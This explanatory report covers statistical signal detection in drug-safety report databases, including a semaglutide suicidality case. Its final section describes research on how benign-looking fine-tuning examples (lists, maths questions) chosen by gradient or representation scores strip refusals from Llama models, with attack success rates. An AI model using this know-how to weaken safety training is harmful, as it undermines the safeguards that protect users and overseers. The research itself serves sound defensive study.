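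Lindquist and colleagues (2000), in *A retrospective evaluation of a data mining approach*, tested how well the flags predicted which drug reactions doctors would later accept. They applied the method to reports from the first quarter of 1993 and looked for the flagged reactions in the 1993 and 2000 editions of *Martindale* and the 2000 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*.

The method identified 107 new positive associations for new drugs. The reference books supported 44% of them, which is the method's positive predictive value. Another 17 of the 107 were unconfirmed, but the researchers could not dismiss them as false. If all 17 were real, the positive predictive value would rise to about 60%. The negative predictive value was 85%, but this figure is much less certain because only 15 combinations became negative associations in that quarter.

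They also compared the BCPNN with the review procedure it was meant to improve. That procedure had produced ten signals from the same period, and the BCPNN identified six of them. Reports of all six later increased more than tenfold, and four of the six entered the reference books. The four signals that the BCPNN did not identify gained few or no further reports, and the books did not list them. In this small sample, the BCPNN identified the signals that proved most important.

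Reference books may omit real reactions, and they may list others partly because a signal drew attention to them. The comparison is still a more demanding test than the captopril example, because it counts every new positive association for new drugs in one period rather than only a known success.

### Age and drug combinations

Shrinkage protects against chance, but it does little when many reports share the same bias. Norén's example is oral polio vaccine and sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. The database contained 257 reports that mentioned both, with an IC of 4.78 and a lower limit of 4.63. Babies and small children receive the vaccine, and SIDS affects only babies, so the two would often appear together even if the vaccine had no effect on the risk.

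To adjust for this, Norén calculated the expected count separately within each age group and added the results. The expected count rose from about 9 to about 111, and the IC fell to 1.19. The lower limit was still 1.00, so the pair remained a signal. The remaining excess does not show that the vaccine causes SIDS. The age groups were broad, some reports gave no age, and a proper investigation would have to consider other differences.

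The IC can also help when many affected patients were taking a second drug, as happened with rifabutin. Norén extends the measure to three items by calculating the IC for a drug and a reaction among reports that mention a second drug, then subtracting the ordinary IC for the first drug and the reaction. The result is positive if the association is stronger when the second drug is present.

The example is terfenadine, an allergy drug that regulators withdrew because it could harm the heart. Ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat, appeared on 63 of 6,083 terfenadine reports, or about 1%. Among the 27 reports that also mentioned ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, it appeared on five, or 19%. The associations between pairs of items would predict about 0.5 such reports. The three-way IC was 2.32, and its lower limit was 1.08. Ketoconazole is known to increase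 terfenadine's risk to the heart, so the calculation detected a real interaction from five reports.

### The gamma-Poisson shrinker

The simplified IC applies the same prior to every pair, and somebody has to choose its strength. The statistician William DuMouchel proposed in 1999 to estimate the prior from the database itself. In this method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, each observed count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the pair's true ratio of observed to expected reports. The prior for λ combines two gamma distributions, a family of curves for positive numbers:

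ω × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − ω) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

One curve can represent the many pairs with ratios near 1, and the other the few with higher ratios. The method fits the prior's five parameters to the counts for all pairs together, then uses that prior to calculate a posterior for each pair. The FDA and MHRA use a summary of this posterior called the empirical Bayes geometric mean.

The simplified IC corresponds to a special case in which the prior is one fixed gamma curve. Tan and colleagues illustrate such a prior with a pair that has one report against an expected 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, but the posterior mean, which amounts to adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, is 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.94.

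Estimating a prior from the data is controversial among statisticians. In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) object that the practice uses the same data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. The resulting intervals can be too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about the prior. Polson and colleagues nevertheless cite DuMouchel's work in drug safety as a good example of sharing information between groups. They say the approximation works best when there are many groups, and a drug-safety database has hundreds of thousands of pairs for estimating five parameters.

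Tan and colleagues note that many drug-reaction pairs have no reports because they are impossible, such as a tablet and an injection-site reaction, and that two gamma curves may not describe such data well. They also warn that the BCPNN may fail to control the false discovery rate, because it does not account for the variation across all pairs together. Shrinkage reduces the number of false signals, but it doesn't guarantee what share of the signals will be real.

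### Borrowing from events of similar meaning

The methods above treat aphthous ulcer and mouth ulceration as separate events, although doctors may use either term for much the same condition. If three reports about a drug use one term and three use the other, neither drug-event pair may look unusual. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting each event borrow information from events with similar meanings.

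The method gives each pair of medical terms a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on their positions in medical classifications. To estimate the IC for a drug and mouth ulceration, it averages the drug's ICs for all terms whose similarity to mouth ulceration is above 0.3, giving more weight to ICs that are more precisely estimated and whose terms are closer in meaning. This average becomes part of the prior for mouth ulceration. The rest of the prior is a broad distribution centred on zero, which limits the error if the similar terms are misleading. The part based on the average gets more weight when the nearest term is closer in meaning.

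Haguinet and colleagues tested this on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. They used FAERS reports through 2019 and checked which reactions each method flagged before the FDA added them to the drug's label.

| | Ordinary IC | IC with borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50.1% | 57.0% |
| Specificity | 74.9% | 67.6% |
| Precision | 16.1% | 14.5% |

Borrowing found 165 reactions that the ordinary IC missed, and it missed three that the ordinary IC found. It also detected reactions about five months earlier on average, although the two methods found 812 of their 1,167 shared reactions in the same quarter. Borrowing also raised more false flags, roughly 1,750 judging by the percentages, or about 11 for each additional real reaction. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time reviewers have and how serious the missed reactions would be. Borrowing helped most in the first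 years after a drug's approval, when reports are scarce and most of its side effects are still unknown.

The choice of similar events also mattered. Haguinet and colleagues tried borrowing equally from all terms in the same broad category of the standard medical dictionary. For meningitis, this brought in pneumonia and the common cold, which weakened the signal. When they weighted terms by similarity instead, bacterial and aseptic meningitis counted most, and the lower limit stayed above zero throughout. For mouth ulceration with another drug, borrowing by similarity produced a signal about two and a half years before the ordinary IC did.

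Similarity of meaning is useful here because a drug that causes one kind of mouth ulcer will often appear in reports of other kinds. Applying the same idea to fine-tuning data would mean assuming that examples with similar text have similar effects on refusals, which would need testing first.

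## Semaglutide reports of suicidal thoughts and the choice of comparison drugs

The PRR, the ROR and the IC all compare a drug with other drugs, and the analyst chooses which ones. A recent dispute about semaglutide shows how much this choice can change the result. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a drug that lowers blood sugar and appetite by imitating a gut hormone. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began a safety review of these drugs. According to The Pharmacist, Iceland's regulator had received reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking semaglutide or liraglutide, an older drug of the same kind.

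Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, analysed the WHO database as it stood on 30 August 2023. It held 30,527 reports on semaglutide, of which 94 mentioned suicidal thoughts, compared with about 65 expected at the rate for the whole database. They also compared semaglutide with each of three drugs: metformin and dapagliflozin, which treat type 2 diabetes, and orlistat, which treats obesity.

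### One drug and four references

Suicidal thoughts appear in 0.31% of semaglutide reports. The table shows how the ROR changes with the comparison drugs. The shares for the three single drugs are estimates calculated from the published ratios.

| Comparison drugs | Share of their reports that mention suicidal thoughts | ROR for semaglutide | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other drugs | 0.21% | 1.45 | 1.18 to 1.77 |
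| Metformin | 0.08% | 3.86 | 2.91 to 5.12 |
| Orlistat | 0.07% | 4.24 | 2.69 to 6.69 |
| Dapagliflozin | 0.06% | 5.56 | 3.23 to 9.60 |

A ratio of 1.45 meets the European rule, which requires only a minimum number of cases and a lower bound above 1. It is below the original PRR threshold of 2 and the 2.5 that the MHRA requires for established medicines. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at semaglutide, liraglutide, and suicidality*, the epidemiologist Ian Douglas said that, as far as he knew, the association was too weak to trigger an MHRA alert. The other three ratios are above 2.5, although the MHRA calculates its ratio differently.

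The higher ratios are based on less data. Judging by the width of the interval, only about 15 dapagliflozin reports mentioned suicidal thoughts. The IC for the same comparison was just 0.70, equivalent to an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.6. About half of the reports in this two-drug comparison were apparently for semaglutide, so its own cases raised the expected count.

Other analysts compared semaglutide with drugs of its own class. In the European database, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* reports an ROR for suicidal events of 2.05 against dulaglutide but 0.51 against liraglutide. *Exploring the association between suicidal thoughts, self-injury, and GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Guirguis, Chiappini and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.73 in the FDA's database against the other GLP-1 drugs combined. That figure uses only reports classified as serious. Dividing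 the same cases by all reports on each drug would give about 2.5.

Two further analyses of the WHO database conflict. One, described by the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024), found no association with GLP-1 drugs. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists (GLP-1 RAs) and suicidality* (2024) covers reports up to January 2024 and gives semaglutide an ROR of 5.82 for suicidal thoughts. Five more months of reports could hardly explain a rise from 1.45 to 5.82, so the analysts probably used a different comparison group or selected reports differently.

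The choice of event matters as much. When Schoretsanitis and colleagues combined all suicidal and self-injurious reactions, semaglutide's ROR against all other drugs fell to 0.55, and for completed suicide it was 0.10. Many reports of suicide concern drugs taken in overdose, which probably makes the expected count too high for other drugs, such as semaglutide, so these low ratios don't show that semaglutide prevents suicide. Overdoses may also explain why Guirguis and colleagues, who counted suicides and suicide attempts along with suicidal thoughts, obtained an ROR of 13.08 for metformin.

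### Confounding by indication

The comparison drugs metformin and dapagliflozin treat diabetes, as semaglutide does, but many people take semaglutide to lose weight. Of the 107 semaglutide reports with any suicidal or self-injurious reaction, 26 listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, 28 listed weight management, and 34 suggested an off-label use, one that regulators had not approved. If people trying to lose weight are more likely to have suicidal thoughts than people being treated for diabetes, semaglutide would have a high ratio even if it had no effect on mood.

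This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for taking a drug is linked to the event. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with insulin and ischaemic stroke. The WHO database contained 167 reports of the pair, when 114 were expected. Diabetes raises the risk of stroke, and people take insulin because they have diabetes. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 reports of the pair, when 166 were expected.

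In an extreme case, the illness a drug treats is listed as the adverse event. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, a disease that causes swelling. The database had 1,707 reports pairing the drug with that disease, when the expected number was 0.6. A doctor would see the mistake at once, but nobody could detect it from the ratio alone.

Confounding can also hide an association. Finasteride, which mostly men take, had 59 reports of breast cancer when 47 were expected, too small an excess to produce a signal. Among men, there were 47 reports when one was expected. The overall excess looked small because the comparison database included many women, who get breast cancer far more often than men.

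Comparing semaglutide with orlistat should reduce the problem, because people also take orlistat to lose weight, yet the ratio was still 4.24. However, orlistat is a much older drug, and most of its reports probably date from before anyone was asking about weight-loss drugs and suicide.

Schoretsanitis and colleagues also tested whether existing mental illness could explain the signal, using antidepressants as a sign of depression or anxiety. Among reports that also listed an antidepressant, the ROR was 4.45. Without those reports it fell to 1.28, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.60, which would still just have counted as a signal under the ROR rule alone. They concluded that the signal had disappeared, because the lower limit of the IC was now −0.10.

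The paper suggests that semaglutide may affect people who are already vulnerable. The ratio of 4.45 is weak evidence for this, because the paper describes the comparison as one with all medications. People who take antidepressants are more likely to have suicidal thoughts whatever else they take, so the high ratio could reflect their depression. The right comparison group would be antidepressant users taking drugs other than semaglutide.

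### Masking

The comparison with all other drugs has a different weakness. The full database includes antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs, whose users often have suicidal thoughts. Reports on these drugs raise the expected count of suicidal thoughts for every other drug.

This effect is called masking. In the invented database below, drug S causes muscle breakdown so often that it hides a weaker association between muscle breakdown and drug X.

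| | All reports | Reports of muscle breakdown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Drug S | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% |
| All other drugs | 95,000 | 285 | 0.3% |

Muscle breakdown is more than three times as common in reports on drug X as in reports on ordinary drugs. A calculation that includes drug S gives the opposite impression:

| Reference for drug X | Observed | Expected at the reference's rate | PRR |
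|---|---|---|---|
| All other drugs, including S | 10 | 15.0 | 0.67 |
| All other drugs, without S | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Drug X meets all three of the original PRR criteria when drug S is excluded from the comparison, but appears to have fewer cases than expected when drug S is included. Shrinkage doesn't fix this because it corrects for small counts, and the problem here is a misleading expected count.

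Fusaroli and colleagues found a real example in venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. Statins, which lower cholesterol, account for 43% of all rhabdomyolysis reports. In 2003, venlafaxine had 15 rhabdomyolysis reports, below the expected 23. After removing the reports that linked statins to rhabdomyolysis, they counted 14 against an expected 6, which was enough for a signal. The ordinary calculation did not produce a signal until 2010.

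An analyst must identify a masking drug before removing it, and a narrower reference may contain a higher concentration of such drugs. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, had 70 reports of anaemia where 23 were expected. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, so a comparison with other leukaemia patients seems fairer. That comparison gave 33 reports where 36 were expected, but three drugs associated with anaemia (ibrutinib, imatinib and venetoclax) made up a third of the smaller reference. The signal may have disappeared because the comparison corrected for leukaemia, or because those three drugs masked it.

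Restricting an analysis to serious reports can also mislead. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug with well-established effects on the heart, had 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152. Among serious reports alone, it had 261 against an expected 291. Cancer patients are frail, so even their milder reactions often count as serious. The restriction therefore removes a smaller share of pembrolizumab's reports than of other drugs' reports, and heart failure makes up a larger share of the other drugs' remaining reports.

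The semaglutide figures are consistent with both masking and confounding. The figure of 1.45 is too low if reports about psychiatric drugs mask a real excess, and 5.56 is too high if people who take diabetes drugs rarely report suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to their treatment. Deciding between these explanations requires information from outside the database, as it would for any reference chosen for fine-tuning data.

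### Publicity, lawsuits and duplicates

News coverage can strongly distort report counts, as it did for autism after the MMR vaccine. Up to 1998, the WHO database contained one such report. After a fraudulent paper, since retracted, claimed a link, the count reached 42 in 1999, compared with an expected 0.4. Reports of autism with other vaccines also became disproportionately common.

Publicity may have affected the semaglutide data too. Schoretsanitis and colleagues extracted their reports less than two months after the European review began. The share of semaglutide reports that listed suicidal or self-injurious reactions rose from zero in 2017 to 0.8% in 2023. Consumers filed 49% of the semaglutide cases but only 31% of the liraglutide cases. Stephen Evans, who helped develop the PRR, told the Science Media Centre that such reports are very prone to bias, including from media coverage,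 and called the evidence for a real effect "extremely weak".

Publicity may not fully explain the signal, because the same review covered liraglutide, which had no signal (ROR 1.04). Semaglutide's growing use for weight loss could also have increased the share of suicidal reactions. Repeating the analysis with only reports from before July 2023 would show how much publicity mattered.

Duplicate reports inflate the observed count. Schoretsanitis and colleagues used data with known duplicates removed, but some may remain because reports often lack the details needed to match them. By this report's calculation, if 14 of the 94 reports were undetected duplicates or existed only because of publicity, the lower bound of the ROR against all other drugs would fall below 1 and that signal would disappear. The ratios against the three single drugs are large enough that the same error would not remove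 those signals.

Reports on different patients can also share a single origin. Docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, had 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, against an expected 101. About 95% of them listed the same seven events, including hair loss, anxiety and emotional distress. Only six other reports in the database had this combination. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports probably came from one court case. When they removed every report with the combination, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, against an expected 97. Confidence intervals don't correct for this problem, because their calculation treats each report as independent evidence.

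### What regulators concluded

Regulators settled the semaglutide question with clinical trials and health records. European regulators reached their conclusion four months before the WHO analysis appeared. According to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024), the committee found the available evidence did not support a causal link and that the product information needed no change.

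One of the studies it considered, by Wang and colleagues, used electronic health records to compare semaglutide with other weight-loss drugs. Evans quoted its hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event occurs in two groups. They were 0.27 for first-time suicidal thoughts and 0.44 for recurrent ones, so both were less common among semaglutide users. Doctors may have chosen different drugs for patients they were worried about, so these figures don't establish that semaglutide protects against suicidal thoughts, but they are hard to reconcile with a large increase in risk.

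Later cohort studies, which follow people who start different drugs, also found no increase. *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death* (2024) used Swedish and Danish national registers to compare GLP-1 drugs with SGLT2 inhibitors, the class that includes dapagliflozin. NEJM Journal Watch reported no difference in suicidality among about 300,000 patients. HealthDay's *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use Not Linked to Increased Suicide Risk* (2025) describes a study by Samantha Shapiro and colleagues that found the same after adjusting for differences between patients.

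On 13 January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels of Wegovy, Saxenda (liraglutide) and Zepbound (tirzepatide). It had pooled data from 107,910 patients in 91 placebo-controlled trials and found no increased risk. It had also compared 1,161,983 people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1,081,155 who started an SGLT2 inhibitor. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found no increased risk of intentional self-harm.

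The warning had been on the labels since the FDA approved these products for weight loss. It was based on experience with older weight-loss medicines, not on the semaglutide reports.

The FDA's cohort is the closest check on the ratio of 5.56 against dapagliflozin, but it measured self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts and included only people with diabetes. The trials partly address these limits, but Schoretsanitis and colleagues point out that the main trials of semaglutide for obesity excluded some people with mental illness, such as those with major depression in the previous two years. The evidence against a general increase in risk is strong, but it is weaker for people with serious mental illness.

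The reports still give mixed results. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, which compares weight-loss drugs in the FDA's database, finds no semaglutide signal for suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or completed suicide. It finds an ROR of 18.1 for liraglutide and completed suicide, but that estimate is based on very few cases and has an interval of about 7 to 47.

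### Reporting standards and the purpose of the method

Because results depend so heavily on the reference, an analyst who can try several references and publish only one has a good chance of finding a signal. Analysts therefore need to report exactly what they compared, but many do not. Khouri and colleagues examined 100 disproportionality studies in 2021, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* summarises their results. They found that 78% of the studies did not clearly define how cases were selected, which reactions counted or which drugs served as comparators, and that 32% gave no threshold for a signal.

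In 2024 an international group published READUS-PV, a checklist for reporting these analyses. Experts from universities, industry and regulators agreed on its contents over several rounds of consultation. Analysts who follow it are expected to describe their cases, their reference group and how they dealt with bias. Schoretsanitis and colleagues followed it, so readers can see all four ratios, but the checklist includes no guidance on which reference group to use or which ratio to believe.

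*Exploring the complexities*, written by employees of the drug company Takeda, argues that journals should perhaps not publish such analyses without supporting evidence. In its example, early analyses found a signal of acute kidney injury with SGLT2 inhibitors. The signal disappeared when analysts compared the drugs with other diabetes treatments, and later studies suggested that the drugs may protect the kidneys. With semaglutide, a similar change of comparison drugs made the signal stronger, so comparing a drug with others for the same condition does not guarantee a more cautious result.

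Some journals have stopped accepting papers based only on side-effect databases. In *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, Michele Fusaroli of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre and Eugène van Puijenbroek of its Dutch counterpart oppose such bans. They compare a disproportionate count to a fire alarm, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fire. Disproportionality analysis is meant to help experts choose which reports to read first, and without it regulators would miss some rare side effects. They think journals should instead require a review of the individual cases and a comparison with other evidence.

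This is a good defence of routine screening, where a false signal takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a weaker one of the semaglutide paper. Regulators had been investigating the question for over a year when the paper appeared, so they did not need to be alerted to it. Schoretsanitis and colleagues also went beyond raising a question by suggesting that the drug's package insert include a precaution for people with psychiatric disorders.

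Reading the cases can also reveal a side effect that the ratio misses. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, which is fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre still identified photosensitivity as a signal in 2009, from 16 reports in eight countries. In 15 of them, montelukast was the only suspected drug. Four patients recovered after they stopped taking it, and in two of them the reaction returned when they started again.

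## Harmless-looking examples in Alpaca and Dolly that weaken refusals

The choice of comparison group determined whether semaglutide looked dangerous, and it also matters in research on fine-tuning data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched Alpaca and Dolly for the examples that most weaken a model's refusals. They scored each example by its similarity to known harmful answers, but the scores were misleading until they added refusals to the comparison.

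Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the two models in the earlier Alpaca and Dolly tests. They first used keywords to remove openly harmful prompts and existing refusals from both collections, so the remaining examples looked harmless. They chose 100 examples, fine-tuned the model on them for five passes, and gave it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the ASR is the share that scored 5. The ASR was 0% before fine-tuning. They trained on each 100-example set five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

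### The gradient score

An example's gradient describes the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. Suppose the model takes a single training step on example z. Its parameters move from θ to

θ′ = θ − η g(z)

where g(z) is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss ℓ measures how improbable the model finds an example's target answer. If the step is small, the loss on a second example z′ falls by about

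ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. If z is a request for party games and z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large positive value means training on the party games example would make the harmful answer more probable.

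He and colleagues used ten harmful requests about illegal activities as anchor examples. They paired each request with a harmful answer and, separately, with refusals, then averaged the gradients on each side. The score for a training example is

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

An example scores highly if training on it would favour the harmful answers over the refusals. The researchers scaled all gradients to the same length because raw gradients favoured short examples. They also used only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, where a refusal usually appears.

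This score is one way to fill in the missing event column, because it estimates each example's effect on refusals without a separate training run for each. But the estimate covers only the first step of training, and Springer and colleagues argue that much of the damage comes later.

He and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation. It uses representations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. For each harmful anchor, they picked the training examples whose representations at the end of the answer were most similar to the anchor's. This method used no refusals.

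### What 100 examples did to the model

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.8%, so the harmless-looking Alpaca examples selected with the gradient method weakened refusals about as much.

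Both chosen sets also did more damage than the whole of Alpaca. The training settings differed, since the model saw the whole collection only once and in larger batches. Even so, that single pass updated the parameters about 400 times, compared with only 25 times for five passes over 100 examples. The result partly addresses the doubt about whether specific examples are responsible for the loss of refusals. It shows that ordinary examples differ in how much harm they do when a model trains on them alone, but not that the chosen 100 caused most of the damage when the model trained on everything.

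Some of these averages come from runs that varied widely. The standard deviation across the five runs was 8.6 points for random Alpaca examples and 17.4 points for the gradient-chosen Dolly examples. The choice of anchors also affected the ASR. In one set of runs, using five harmful anchors instead of ten cut it from 54.8% to 17.1%. With anchors about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the top 100 Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 40.2%.

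The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged other models:

| Model | Random | Chosen by representation | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The gap between random and chosen examples was smaller on the two models outside the Llama 2 family. An example's harmful effect therefore seems to carry over partly to other models and to depend partly on the model used to choose it.

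### Refusals as a comparison group

He and colleagues ranked the examples with and without the refusals to test whether the refusals were necessary. They then fine-tuned the model on the top 100 examples in each ranking and, separately, on the bottom 100. If a ranking is good, fine-tuning on its top 100 should produce a high ASR and fine-tuning on its bottom 100 a low one.

| Score | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
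|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When the ranking did not use refusals, the Alpaca examples ranked safest did slightly more damage than those ranked most harmful, and the order for Dolly was almost reversed. When the ranking used refusals, the order was correct for both datasets, and the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did less damage than random examples.

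He et al. speculate that factors not captured by similarity to harmful answers may also raise the ASR, so they added the refusals. Suppose one training example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful answers and 0.32 to the refusals, perhaps because all of them are fluent English prose. A second example has similarities of 0.10 and −0.05. The first looks more harmful if we rank by similarity to harmful answers alone. Subtracting the similarity to refusals reverses the order, with the first scoring −0.02 and the second 0.15.

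The refusals, like the reports on other drugs in a PRR, provide a baseline for judging the raw figure. A drug may have many reports of liver failure only because it has many reports of everything. Similarly, an example may be close to harmful answers only because it is close to most answers. The analogy is loose, because the gradient score subtracts one similarity from another and involves no counts.

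The test covered only the 200 examples at the two ends of the ranking, out of roughly 52,000 in Alpaca. It does not show how well the score ranks the rest, which is nearly all the data a developer would have to judge.

### Lists and maths as a reporting table

When He and colleagues read the chosen examples, they noticed many lists and maths questions. With the illegal-activity anchors, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca prompts were requests for a list, such as five activities to keep children occupied. With the hate-speech anchors, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions. All the top Alpaca examples chosen by representation had answers written as lists or bullet points.

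A list request is a surface marker, a property visible in the text, so these counts fit in a two-by-two table, with chosen examples in place of reports on drug X and list requests in place of the event. The PRR is then the share of list requests among the chosen examples divided by their share among the rest.

The second share is hard to establish because He and colleagues do not say how common list requests or maths questions are in Alpaca as a whole, and no published figure for either seems to exist. The nearest is in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 27.6% of Alpaca answers were written point by point. That figure counts answers rather than requests, and a request for a list can get an answer in another form. For example, one of the chosen prompts asks for a list of three planets, and its answer names them in a single sentence. Li and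 colleagues may also have used the version of Alpaca with newer answers from GPT-4, which contains 52,002 pairs according to *MADS* (2026).

Without the true background rates, one can only calculate the PRR for a range of possible values:

| Assumed share among the other Alpaca examples | PRR for list requests (45 of 100) | PRR for maths (32 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.5 | 16 |
| 5% | 9 | 6.4 |
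| 10% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 27.6% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

List requests would meet the original PRR threshold of 2 if they made up no more than 22.5% of the other examples, and maths questions if they made up no more than 16%. The expected count is missing, but anyone with a copy of Alpaca could estimate it by sorting a few hundred random prompts by hand. For lists, this gap is a bigger source of uncertainty than chance, because even at a background rate of 27.6%, the chi-squared would be about 15, well above the threshold of 4.

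For Dolly, the published figures match better. About half of the top examples had answers that began as a list, but Li and colleagues found point-by-point answers in only 8% of the collection. Dolly has about 15,000 examples and Alpaca about 52,000, according to *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025). The PRR for lists in Dolly would be about 6.5 if both groups of researchers counted lists in roughly the same way.

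The PRR also depends on which property is treated as the drug. If 10% of the other Alpaca examples are list requests, the PRR is 4.5. A developer might prefer to know how much more likely a list request is to be chosen than any other prompt, and that ratio is 7.3. The ROR is 7.4 in either direction, so it is the safer choice when it is unclear which property should be treated as the drug.

The ratio, however large, shows only which examples the score ranks highly. A score that ranked lists highly for a reason unrelated to safety would produce the same table. A developer has to train a model on lists to find out whether they do any harm.

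### Training on lists and maths directly

He and colleagues did this with three more sets of 100 examples. They used keywords such as "Calculate" or "Give a list of" to find maths questions and list requests in Alpaca, and picked 100 of each at random. They also picked 100 random examples of any kind and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning.

| 100 examples from Alpaca | ASR after fine-tuning | Standard deviation |
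|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Random list requests | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Random maths questions | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

The rewriting experiment is the most informative of the three. List requests differ from other prompts in topic as well as format, but this experiment kept the questions the same and changed only the form of the answers. The ASR more than quadrupled, so format causes at least part of the damage.

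The rewritten answers weakened refusals more than the genuine list requests did, possibly because every rewritten answer was a list, while the keyword search selected requests, some of which were answered in ordinary sentences. If so, a table that counted answers by format would be more useful than one that counted requests.

He and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on lists may teach the model to begin with "1." where it would otherwise have begun with an apology. Alignment seems to depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, and once the model has written the number, it is unlikely to refuse. This would also explain why such a small change to the answers had such a large effect. The explanation fits maths less obviously, although many maths answers in Alpaca also start with the result.

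Another possibility is that any very uniform set of examples would do similar damage. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this from Llama 3.1 in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They took 1,000 Alpaca questions, removed any wording about style, and made versions that asked for the answer as a list or as a poem. GPT-4o wrote new answers for each version. The researchers also rewrote 2,134 harmful requests in the same styles, so they could test every combination of training style and request style.

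Fine-tuning raised the ASR in every case, and the list versions raised it most overall, even on harmful requests in other styles. The poem versions were just as uniform but raised it less, so uniformity can't fully explain the effect of lists. Training data that kept the questions' original mixture of styles raised the ASR least.

The ASR rose most sharply when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. For example, a model trained on lists became especially likely to comply with requests for harmful lists. This complicates the 2024 results because many of the 520 test requests are for step-by-step instructions or a tutorial, and the same models might have looked safer on requests with different wording. Xiao and colleagues also found that mixing in more examples with no requested style largely prevented the sharp rise.

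### What the score found beyond format

Format explains only part of what the 2024 methods found. The 100 Alpaca examples chosen by representation were all lists and gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 71.0%, while randomly chosen list requests gave 39.4%. The examples chosen by gradient gave 66.5%, although fewer than half of their prompts requested a list.

A test on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems, gives clearer evidence because every example is maths, so a score that only detected maths could not separate the harmful examples from the rest. He et al. used the gradient score to choose 100 problems from each end of the ranking and also measured how well the model then solved new problems.

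| 100 examples from GSM8K | ASR | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 53.4% | 21.0% |
| Random | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| Bottom of the ranking | 19.4% | 19.2% |

Training on the bottom 100 raised the model's maths accuracy by only 0.8 points from 18.4%, compared with 2.6 points for each of the other sets, but the model also answered far fewer harmful requests afterwards. The difference in ASR between the bottom and random sets is less certain than it looks, because both had standard deviations above 15 points.

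The representation method failed this test. Its top 100 problems gave an ASR of 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%, the reverse of what a developer would want. It had worked very well on Alpaca, perhaps because both the harmful anchors and much of Alpaca contained lists. In GSM8K, similarity to the anchors must have reflected some other feature.

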